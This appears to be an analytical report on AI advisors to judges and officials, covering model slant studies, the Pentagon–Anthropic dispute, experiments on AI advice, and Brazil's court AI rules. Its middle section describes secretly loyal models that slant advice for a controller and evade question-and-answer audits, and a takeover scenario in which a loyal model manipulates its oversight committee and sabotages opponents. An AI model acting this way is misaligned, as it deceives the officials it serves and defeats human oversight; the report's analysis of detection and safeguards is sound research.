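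These purchases do not mean that officials received the same answers as users of X. A government version of Grok can have its own system prompt, so an edit to the bot on X need not affect it. But every version built on the same model may share behavior learned in training. The July searches are therefore more worrying for officials than the May edit, even though the edit looks more sinister.

### A slant that nobody has to plan

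A model can also push its users towards an opinion without its owner directing it to. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on six models, including Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The study used 220 questions with no agreed answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI.

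The researchers first made each model pick a side six times per question, and used its answers to determine what they call its own position. They then asked the same question in three other ways, each in a fresh conversation. In one, the user asked for the strongest argument for a given side. In another, the user presented the question as a hypothetical and leaned towards one side. In the third, the user faced the decision personally and also stated a leaning. Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with a positive score meaning that the reply favoured the tested model's own position.

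Every question thus produced a pair of scores, one from a user who leaned the model's way and one from a user who leaned the other way. Two figures summarise the pair:

model's influence = (score with an agreeing user + score with a disagreeing user) ÷ 2

user's influence = (score with an agreeing user − score with a disagreeing user) ÷ 2

A model that argues whatever the user wants scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. A model that scores +3 and +1 favours the same side whoever is asking, so its influence is 2 and the user's is 1.

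When the user asked for an argument, all six models complied almost perfectly, and the user's influence averaged 3.87. The models differed widely when a user wanted help with a question. On public policy, GPT, Ministral and Qwen mostly followed the user's leaning, while Grok pushed its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies, but for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 per cent. All six models pushed their views more than four times harder on moral questions than on policy.

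In the hypothetical conversations, the models criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46 per cent of the time when they disagreed with it and 16 per cent when they agreed. In 85 per cent of those one-sided replies, the model did not mention having a view of its own.

Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the three models whose internals are public. On policy questions Ministral followed its users almost completely, yet a simple classifier could identify from the model's internal activity which side it had picked, with 88 per cent accuracy against a baseline of 53 per cent. When the researchers pushed that activity away from the model's own side, the advice reversed in two of the three models. Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76. So the internal signal helped produce the slant, at least in those two.

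The study has several limits as evidence about courts. None of the questions asked how to apply a statute to a case file. The users always stated a leaning, which a careful judge might not do. Each type of conversation used a single English template. AI models did all the scoring, with no human ratings to check it against. The researchers could not examine the internals of Grok, Claude or GPT. Grok pushed its own position on policy, but the study did not compare that position with Musk's.

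Still, it shows that a common slant can arise without anyone planning it. If every judge in a country consulted a model like Grok 4.6 on a close case, the model might pull them all in one direction, and any mistakes they shared as a result would be correlated error. A model like Ministral would instead confirm whatever each judge already thought, so the judges would go on disagreeing, but more confidently. Buying the same model for everyone therefore does not always make decisions more alike.

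A supplier's ordinary safety settings can affect officials too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts because of limits Anthropic had set for the general public. Nothing in the later court record suggests that anyone at Anthropic intended this, and the company worked with the agency to fix it.

### The neutrality order

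The government made its influence over suppliers explicit on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Contracts must include these terms, and a supplier that breaks them may have to pay for the model's removal. The Office of Management and Budget issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

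The administration argues that taxpayers should not fund tools that distort facts to serve an ideology. The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers. That did happen, and a public office is entitled to reject such a product. The order also lets suppliers meet its neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their system prompts, specifications and test results, a provision that would help litigants if courts adopted it. A hidden line about environmental reports, like the one in the quarry example, would plainly violate the neutrality requirement.

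The main objection is that the executive branch decides what counts as neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma and names no conservative one. A company that wants federal contracts can infer that a progressive slant is more likely to get it into trouble than a conservative one.

The Foundation for American Innovation sees nothing improper in an administration having views about how its models should behave, but points out that companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate its wishes without being ordered to. Administrations of either party can be tempted to use this influence. The Foundation recalls that White House officials under President Biden pressed social media companies to remove posts and talked publicly about antitrust action. Two courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court later reversed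 them without deciding that question, because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Defense Department threatened Anthropic after the company refused its demands over how the military could use Claude. The dispute was not about what Claude should tell people, but officials could make the same threats to influence that.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough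 for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Department would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and others, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

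A single social media post led civilian agencies to quickly cut off many officials' access to Claude. The GSA suspended it on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked it immediately. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed it and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which is supposed to regulate with some independence from the White House, told staff to make Claude inaccessible.

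An office can drop a chatbot in an afternoon, but the Department itself took seven months to replace Claude in Maven, a system it used to analyse intelligence (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*), even with the defence secretary demanding it. The Department's instructions of 5 March allowed 180 days for the removal, which ran out at the start of September. That month the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90 per cent of the classified work had moved (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to finish by October while rolling out models tuned for the military (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported in early October that the Department had stopped using Claude.

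The Department argues that it cannot depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Department could call to request an exception to its restrictions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, took that as a demand for a role in approving operations. He also warned that the company might disable Claude or change how it behaves during a conflict. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more moderately that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

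Anthropic replies that its restrictions were only written terms, and that it could not enforce them technically, see the Department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and the Department tests each replacement before using it. Anthropic's lawyers argued that the government was punishing the company for its opinions.

The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But she accepted that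 the Department was free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority found it reasonable to fear that a model with too many constraints might shut down during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

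Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

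The technical evidence in this case is fairly reassuring for a court choosing an AI advisor. A supplier that delivers a fixed model to its customer's own systems cannot rewrite the model's instructions overnight, as somebody at xAI did with the bot on X. The supplier can still influence the model through training and the next version, so it is sensible to test each new version before use.

The political evidence is less reassuring. Glass Lewis changed its voting advice under pressure that threatened its business less directly than the designation threatened Anthropic's. Anthropic did not give in, and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. A smaller supplier, privately asked to make its model favor the tax authority slightly, would know that refusing could be expensive. Far fewer people would know about such a request than about Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which the whole industry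 read.

### Small nudges in every branch

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that when offices in every branch rely on the same few models, a supplier can multiply its power by slightly nudging the models' output everywhere. The Foundation is not neutral in the Pentagon dispute, since it joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but its argument applies to presidents as well as suppliers.

The number of offices is only part of the argument. The branches of government are meant to check each other, and a shared advisor can weaken several checks together. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency wants to stretch a statute. The plan survives only if the agency's lawyer clears it, a congressional committee's staff raise no objection, and a judge upholds it. If each is an even chance, the plan gets through one time in eight:

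0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 12.5 per cent

Steering the judge's advisor by 5 points raises this only slightly:

0.50 × 0.50 × 0.55 = 13.75 per cent

If all three consult the same steered model, the plan does noticeably better:

0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 16.6 per cent

The plan now succeeds a third more often than before, compared with a tenth more often when only the judge is affected. This assumes that the lawyer, the staff and the judge all ask the model the question and respond equally to its answer, which may well not be true.

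A secret loyalty would be one way to steer a model's advice. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the research organisation Forethought of work by Kwon and colleagues, describes how such loyalties vary in what triggers them and what they lead to. The trigger can range from a single narrow cue to the model's continuous assessment of its situation, and the response from one fixed action to whatever the model judges useful. A model with a narrow loyalty might slant its advice only when a particular company's name appeared, while one with a broad loyalty would recognise any dispute affecting that company's interests, named or not, and adapt its advice to suit. The broad kind would be far more useful to a controller who wanted to influence courts, because nobody can foresee which cases will matter.

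Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have built demonstration models with secret loyalties that question-and-answer tests alone fail to expose. Their paper is a call for research and does not claim that anyone has deployed such a model.

In Kastner's scenario, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the head of a leading AI company secretly makes its models loyal to him in 2027. The president then creates a committee to oversee the company, but its members take advice from the company's model. When some of them consider seizing more power, the model talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Later it helps persuade the government to merge rival AI projects into the company's. It writes speeches for ambitious people everywhere, but it gives the company head and his allies better help and occasionally sabotages his opponents. The president and Congress stay in office,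 but the company head makes the real decisions.

The group's members put the chance of a company head becoming a dictator with AI's help at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming AI itself does not take over, but they call these figures guesses. The scenario also assumes that one company is well ahead of all the others, that developers can give a model the goals they want, and that nobody else can check those goals. Kastner admits some tension between the last two assumptions, since a plotter who cannot inspect a model's goals cannot be sure that it is loyal to him.

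Federal offices currently buy from a market with several competing suppliers, which does not fit the assumption of a single leader. The Pentagon tested three other companies' models as replacements for Claude and completed the change within the year. A committee that could ask a rival's model for a second opinion would have been much harder to manipulate. But the Pentagon picked its replacements from suppliers willing to accept its terms, and each such choice makes the remaining suppliers a little more alike in what they will agree to.

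### What limits hidden steering

Some evidence suggests that subtle influence from chatbots barely changes voters' politics, but that evidence applies much less to officials. Pradhan and colleagues cite work by Aldahoul and colleagues finding that ordinary conversation with a model nobody has steered can move people's views too little to detect. Most adults have held their views on taxes or immigration for years, whereas a judge may never have thought about whether two missing water-quality reports amount to a serious breach. Small effects are also hard to detect in experiments, and one that a study missed could still change many decisions across a court system.

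A better reply is that defenders have some advantages. Kwon and colleagues point out that a secret loyalty serves a specific person or organisation, which gives investigators somewhere to start. Few people have both the power to alter a government's AI model and a reason to do it. A tester could list them, write pairs of cases that differ only in whose interests are at stake, and compare the model's advice within each pair. An accidental bias might concern anything, so nobody can draw up a similar list for it.

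A plotter inside a company also takes a serious risk. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending models against hidden objectives, lists criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider who gets caught, while a foreign state risks diplomatic repercussions and perhaps sanctions. The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent insiders from making models loyal to those insiders, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing a model from developing bad goals of its own. It recommends starting with transparency about what AI companies are doing and later adding tamper-proof oversight of all their employees.

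These advantages shrink if the person who benefits is in charge of the investigation. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that every American body now in a position to evaluate the leading models for the government belongs to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or to the supplier, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president. The executive also grants export licences for advanced chips, enforces antitrust law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy.

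The Foundation therefore wants Congress to give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new body with similar protection. Suppliers might welcome this, because a company that regularly submits its models to outside examination can tell an official who asks for a hidden favour that the examiners would probably find it. The examiners might miss it, however, because auditors who can only put questions to a model do much worse than those with access to its internals and training data. Independent researchers can begin without a statute. Congressional offices mostly use ordinary commercial products, so anyone with a subscription can already test much of what their staff use.

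## Experiments on whether advice changes decisions

The best trial of computer advice with a real judge took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. A simple risk score made the judge about 6 percentage points more likely to follow its recommendation. That is close to the 5-point effect assumed in the hypothetical example of an AI advisor, but a language model, unlike the score, can also give arguments and answer questions. Experiments with language models, mostly on members of the public, have found effects of 1 to 21 points.

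### A risk score in Wisconsin

Soon after an arrest, a judge in Dane County decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The calculation is simple arithmetic, so the experiment with it is part of the history of AI advice.

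Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in which court staff calculated an algorithmic score in every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Across 1,891 cases, they found that showing the judge the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

That finding hides some influence. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the score's recommendation, including the cases in which the judge never saw it. Their counts give these percentages:

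| | Judge not shown the score | Judge shown the score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation | 69.9 | 75.5 |
| Demanded cash when the score recommended it | 43.3 | 51.6 |
| Released on a signature when the score recommended it | 85.1 | 88.6 |
| Demanded cash, all cases | 25.2 | 25.6 |

The last row barely changes because the score pushed the judge towards cash in some cases and away from it in others. A controller who wanted more people to pay bail would push only towards cash. When the score recommended cash, it moved the judge towards cash by about 8 points, though this estimate is less certain than the 5.6-point rise in agreement, which has a standard error of 2.

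In the trial, the judge saw the score in only half of all cases and went against it in about a quarter of those. The judge's decisions did not become more accurate. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges as following a score more closely when they see one in more of their cases. If real judges behave this way, the trial understates how closely they would follow a score provided in every case.

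### How judges use and ignore scores

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites three studies that found judges frequently overrode risk scores, including the one from Dane County. Another covered Virginia, which introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, and found that the score's influence fell over time.

Judges depart from scores in systematic ways, however. In Virginia, they were more lenient than the score recommended towards some defendants, depending on the defendant's age, marital status and employment, and they gave black defendants longer sentences. The same advice can therefore affect people differently, and an audit of the advice alone would miss this.

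A study of 62 bail judges found that a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode its scores, apparently because they paid attention to aggravating circumstances that the algorithm did not use. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. So a judge who rejects an algorithm's advice is independent of it but may be relying on worse information.

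Judges seem much more willing to follow a person's advice than a printed score. The review cites a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A prosecutor can explain why a particular defendant is dangerous, while a score gives a judge little reason to change their mind. A language model can also explain its advice, which is one reason to expect it to influence judges more than a score does.

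### Language models and real court files

When a company sues over a consumer debt and the defendant does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, but the court must first check the paperwork. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 per cent had defects serious enough to rule out judgment, such as a debt that was too old.

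They then built an assistant using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The assistant recommends an answer for each requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the file. They asked 66 law students to review 12 real cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Those with it were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26 per cent less time.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that unaided students got right. The gain of 5.3 points is net of these errors, so the advice must have changed more than 5 answers in 100.

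Students could check the advice quickly because the answers were in the files. If the assistant gave the wrong date for the last payment, they could click on the quotation and see the correct date. A judge who asks whether two missing water-quality reports are a "serious" breach has no passage to look up, so steering would be harder to catch in a close case. Students also had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice what the court's own staff can usually spare.

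Worledge and colleagues review three earlier experiments on AI help with legal work, two with law students and one with four software lawyers. In the largest, with 206 students, AI highlighting of a legal complaint cut the time students took by 30 per cent, while AI summaries saved no time. These experiments measured speed and quality, and do not show whether AI advice changes which side wins.

### Advice to the public

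AI advice can make people's decisions more alike, even when the AI flatters each of them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone and others after chatting with an AI.

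The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet the chats brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the AI would push people further apart. A version told to be more flattering brought people together less, but did not push them apart.

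This complicates the earlier conclusion from Pradhan and colleagues' tests that judges would go on disagreeing if they consulted a model that follows its users' leanings. The participants in this experiment apparently took in facts and counter-arguments along with the flattery. They also became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. A court might welcome such an effect, unless the judges were all converging on a mistake.

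Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect flattery discount it, so it distorts their decisions only when it is stronger than they are used to. If they are right, hidden steering should influence decisions more than flattery does, because people who don't know about it can't discount it.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after discussing it with an AI, with another person or with nobody. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations were much the same in all three groups. A survey showing that judges trust their AI model would therefore be weak evidence of how much it influences their decisions.

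AI used for persuasion is much more effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a children's charity. In another of the paper's experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The AI raised agreement by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions. These points measure strength of agreement, so they do not measure pull. But among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

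The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Courts often limit the length of lawyers' written arguments and let each side answer the other, but a judge's private conversation with a model has no such length limit and no opposing side to respond.

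### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly steer its users' views. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

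Eight weeks later, support for a basic income of $1,500 a month had moved by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. A more sensitive scale based on three questions showed a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. Among other participants, who had used the normal chatbot for eight weeks, a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view moved support by 21 points.

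This result is good evidence against the fear that a company could swing an election by quietly editing a system prompt. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Four in ten users never saw it mentioned. When it came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the steered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to recommend it.

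The lack of openings and the brief mentions probably explain the weak effect better than voters having already made up their minds, since Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it. Neither the lack of openings nor the brevity would apply to a judge with a close case, because the judge supplies the opening by asking about the case and the whole reply is about it.

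A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to that situation. Before the main test, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed it to present social media favourably to some users and to give others a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

A rough conversion shows what this could mean for a yes-or-no decision. If a group is evenly divided and its opinions follow a bell curve, the share of people who change sides is about 0.4 (the height of the curve at its midpoint) times the shift:

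0.4 × 0.168 = 0.067, or about 7 points

A judge has some protection that these users lacked. Lawyers for both parties will have argued the point, and the judge has to give reasons, which an appeal court may read. Giving reasons protects less if the model also drafts them. But if an official tool starts to seem biased, judges cannot simply switch to a rival as customers can.

### Models that apply the law more strictly than judges

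A shared advisor could also change how judges decide even if nobody steers the advisor. Legal scholars distinguish formalists, who follow rules and precedents whatever the result, from realists, who also consider whether the result is fair or sensible. In two studies, the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran found that language models are mostly formalists, while American judges often are not.

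In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the precedent supported the conviction. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, much as the students did, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and not by the precedent. When the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40 per cent of the judges.

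Telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy, or to decide as a legal realist, did not make it more like the judges in this respect. In 12 of 14 repeats with other settings or models, the AI's decisions were still closer to the students' than to the judges', although several newer models showed some sympathy.

The second study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case. It repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Under Nebraska law, the injured passenger would get $750,000 for pain and suffering. Kansas law capped this at $250,000. Half the versions were set in Wyoming, which has a strict rule applying the law of the place where the accident happened. The others were set in South Dakota, which uses a more flexible standard that usually favours the state where both people live.

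| Decision-maker | Model released | Followed the law, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 90 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 75 |
| Federal judges | | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 50 |

All these models are more than a year old. GPT-4.1, which also runs the Los Angeles assistant, scored 50 per cent because it applied the law of the parties' shared home state every time, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. If every judge in Wyoming had followed it, they would all have made the same mistake.

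Posner and Saran doubt that every departure behind the judges' low figure of 52 per cent was a mistake. South Dakota's standard arguably allows either answer, which would make some versions close cases. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied Kansas law in 31 per cent of their cases, while the experiment's designers thought it was correct in 46 per cent.

GPT-5 and the judges differed most when the case was in South Dakota, the accident had happened in Nebraska and both people lived in Kansas. GPT-5 always applied the cap. Only 18 per cent of judges did so when the injured passenger was the more sympathetic party, and 33 per cent when the driver was. Each percentage comes from only a handful of judges, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. If judges adopted GPT-5's answer, most such passengers would receive $500,000 less, though presumably nobody at OpenAI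 intended that result.

Formalists would call this an improvement, since Kansas's legislature set the cap and judges should not avoid it. Realists would answer that judges' departures soften harsh rules and help the public accept the law. Posner and Saran point out that if strict rule-following made a better judge, law students would be better judges than professionals. They also suggest that a legal system benefits from having judges with different philosophies, and that it would lose this benefit if all its judges consulted the same formalist advisor.

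An insurer that supports damages caps could also notice this accidental shift and press the supplier to keep it, which would be a form of capture.

These experiments did not measure how much AI advice would change judges' decisions, because Posner and Saran tested only the models and the judges in the earlier experiments had no AI advice.

### What the measured effects do to the formula

In the invented country with 2,000 judges, they consult the advisor in 36,000 close cases a year. Multiplying by each measured effect gives very different totals:

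| Source of the figure | Pull, in points | Changed decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden argument during ordinary use | 1 | 360 |
| Original assumption | 5 | 1,800 |
| Dane County, all recommendations | 5.6 | 2,016 |
| Slanted chat about a set subject | about 6.7 | about 2,400 |
| Dane County, recommendations of cash bail | 8.3 | about 3,000 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 21 | 7,560 |

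Only the experiments with the hidden argument and the slanted chat measured the effect of steering itself. The Dane County trial compared having a score with having none, and the open conversation was compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. A range of 1 to 7 points is therefore the most reasonable guess, though it comes from experiments on voters. The estimates for the Manne seminars and for ISS are much higher, at about 16 and 25 points. But the seminars lasted two weeks, and the fund managers ISS advises don't have to explain their votes in a judgment.

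Twenty loyal appointees would change 300 decisions a year. At the low end of this range, the advisor changes only slightly more than that, and it may change none. At the high end, it changes eight times as many. The case for taking shared advisors seriously therefore depends on whether a judge's question about a case is more like the social media chat or more like everyday use, and it seems much closer to the social media chat.

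If the government cares about only 100 close cases a year, as in the comparison with Hungary, a larger pull does not help it much. A pull of 6.7 points changes four results and a pull of 21 points changes about 13, while loyal judges would change 50.

### The missing test with judges

The biggest gap is the lack of long-term evidence from judges who use language models in real cases. Virginia's judges paid less attention over time to the scores they were given. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, people who used AI at least weekly converged more after AI advice than less frequent users did. Judges could become more sceptical or more trusting with experience, and a study lasting an afternoon cannot show which.

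Courts can run randomised field trials. *Triage Score* (2026), for example, uses data from a second randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah. A court could test AI case summaries in the same way, by giving them to judges only in even-numbered cases and following the results, including appeals, for several years. Such a trial could measure the effects of honest advice but not of steered advice, because no court should give judges slanted summaries about real people.

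Mock cases would avoid that problem. The judges in the car accident experiment spent up to 50 minutes on an invented file. Researchers could add an AI memo to such a file, give half the judges an honest version and the rest a slanted one, and tell all of them about the difference afterwards.

They would need far more decisions than the earlier experiments collected. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, when the case could go either way, each group needs roughly 4 ÷ pull² decisions. For a pull of 7 points, that is:

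4 ÷ 0.07² = about 800 decisions per group

With 61 judges deciding one case each, researchers could reliably detect the effect of advice only if it shifted decisions by about 36 percentage points or more. Detecting a 7-point shift would take 160 judges deciding ten short cases each, and probably more judges than that, because decisions by the same judge tend to be similar. A national judicial academy could recruit 160 judges at its ordinary training courses.

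## Brazil's court-run systems and the safeguards open to other courts

Brazil's courts build many of their own AI tools, and a council headed by the president of the Supreme Court writes the rules for those tools. This largely keeps the executive from controlling them, whereas in Poland a ministry runs the software that assigns cases. But Brazil's arrangement gives the judiciary's leaders, who also supervise judges' conduct, influence over the advice other judges receive.

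### A judge with 2,000 cases a year

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that Brazil had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023 and that the average judge closes more than 2,000 a year. That is 8.6 final rulings per working day, which leaves less than an hour for each, even before hearings and interim orders. Ferrari is a federal judge who helped draft the current AI rules, which may explain the article's favourable view of them.

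Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, moved to a civil court in 2025 only because he was willing to use AI on its "absurd" volume of repetitive work. He told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he constantly reminds his staff to check everything and that his use of AI was far from blind delegation.

Many judges began with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, often on personal subscriptions, and used them to summarise files or compare witness statements. Courts then developed their own tools, of which Ferrari and colleagues describe several:

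- ASSIS, at Rio de Janeiro's state court, drafts decisions from the case file and earlier case law.
- Chat-JT serves the labour courts. Its developers trained it on rulings from every level of those courts, partly to help judges follow prevailing precedents.
- Logos, at the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, prepares case reports and draft rulings. The court was arranging training on it for its own judges in November 2026, according to Bonin (2026), in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*.
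- MARIA, at the Supreme Court, drafts summaries and headnotes. The court developed it with private companies that it found through a public call, as Itabira Online reported.

Athos, an older tool at the Superior Court of Justice, may matter more than any of these. It groups appeals that raise the same legal question so that the court can settle them all with one precedent, but it does not suggest an answer. Staff used it for 40 per cent of the new questions that the court recognised in 2020 and 2021. Whoever controls the grouping can influence which questions get a binding answer, and a single ruling may then decide thousands of cases.

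Most of the tools have a much smaller reach. The National Council of Justice (CNJ) counted 157 AI projects in 43 courts in its survey *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). Courts mostly did not share their tools with each other, according to minutes of the national AI committee's December 2025 meeting (CNJ, 2025). The Amazonas state court piloted a drafting tool that began in one appeal judge's office and lets each judge's team adapt the style of the drafts (Gusmão, 2026, *Inteligência artificial vai acelerar processos no Tribunal de Justiça do AM*).

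The number of projects is a poor guide to how many models the courts depend on, though. Fifty court tools could all run on one company's model, and a judge with a personal subscription might be using that model too.

### What judges may ask

The main rules are in the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). It bans a few uses outright, including emotion recognition and tools whose results nobody can review. It also bars courts from using AI to predict crime from people's characteristics or behaviour as a basis for rulings. That would apparently rule out the risk score the Wisconsin judge received.

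Other uses are either high-risk or low-risk. High-risk uses include evaluating evidence and concluding how the law applies to particular facts. Courts must assess the impact of high-risk tools and audit them regularly, and nobody may use private or external models for these purposes. Low-risk uses include summarising documents, finding precedents, and drafting text on a judge's instructions.

In the quarry case, a judge could not ask ChatGPT whether two missing water-quality reports amount to a "serious" breach. The judge could ask a court's own tool, provided the court had assessed and audited it. Ferrari and colleagues read the rules more strictly and say that judges may not ask any generative AI what to decide. The text of the rules is less strict than that, banning AI as an autonomous decision-maker without the judge's guidance and review.

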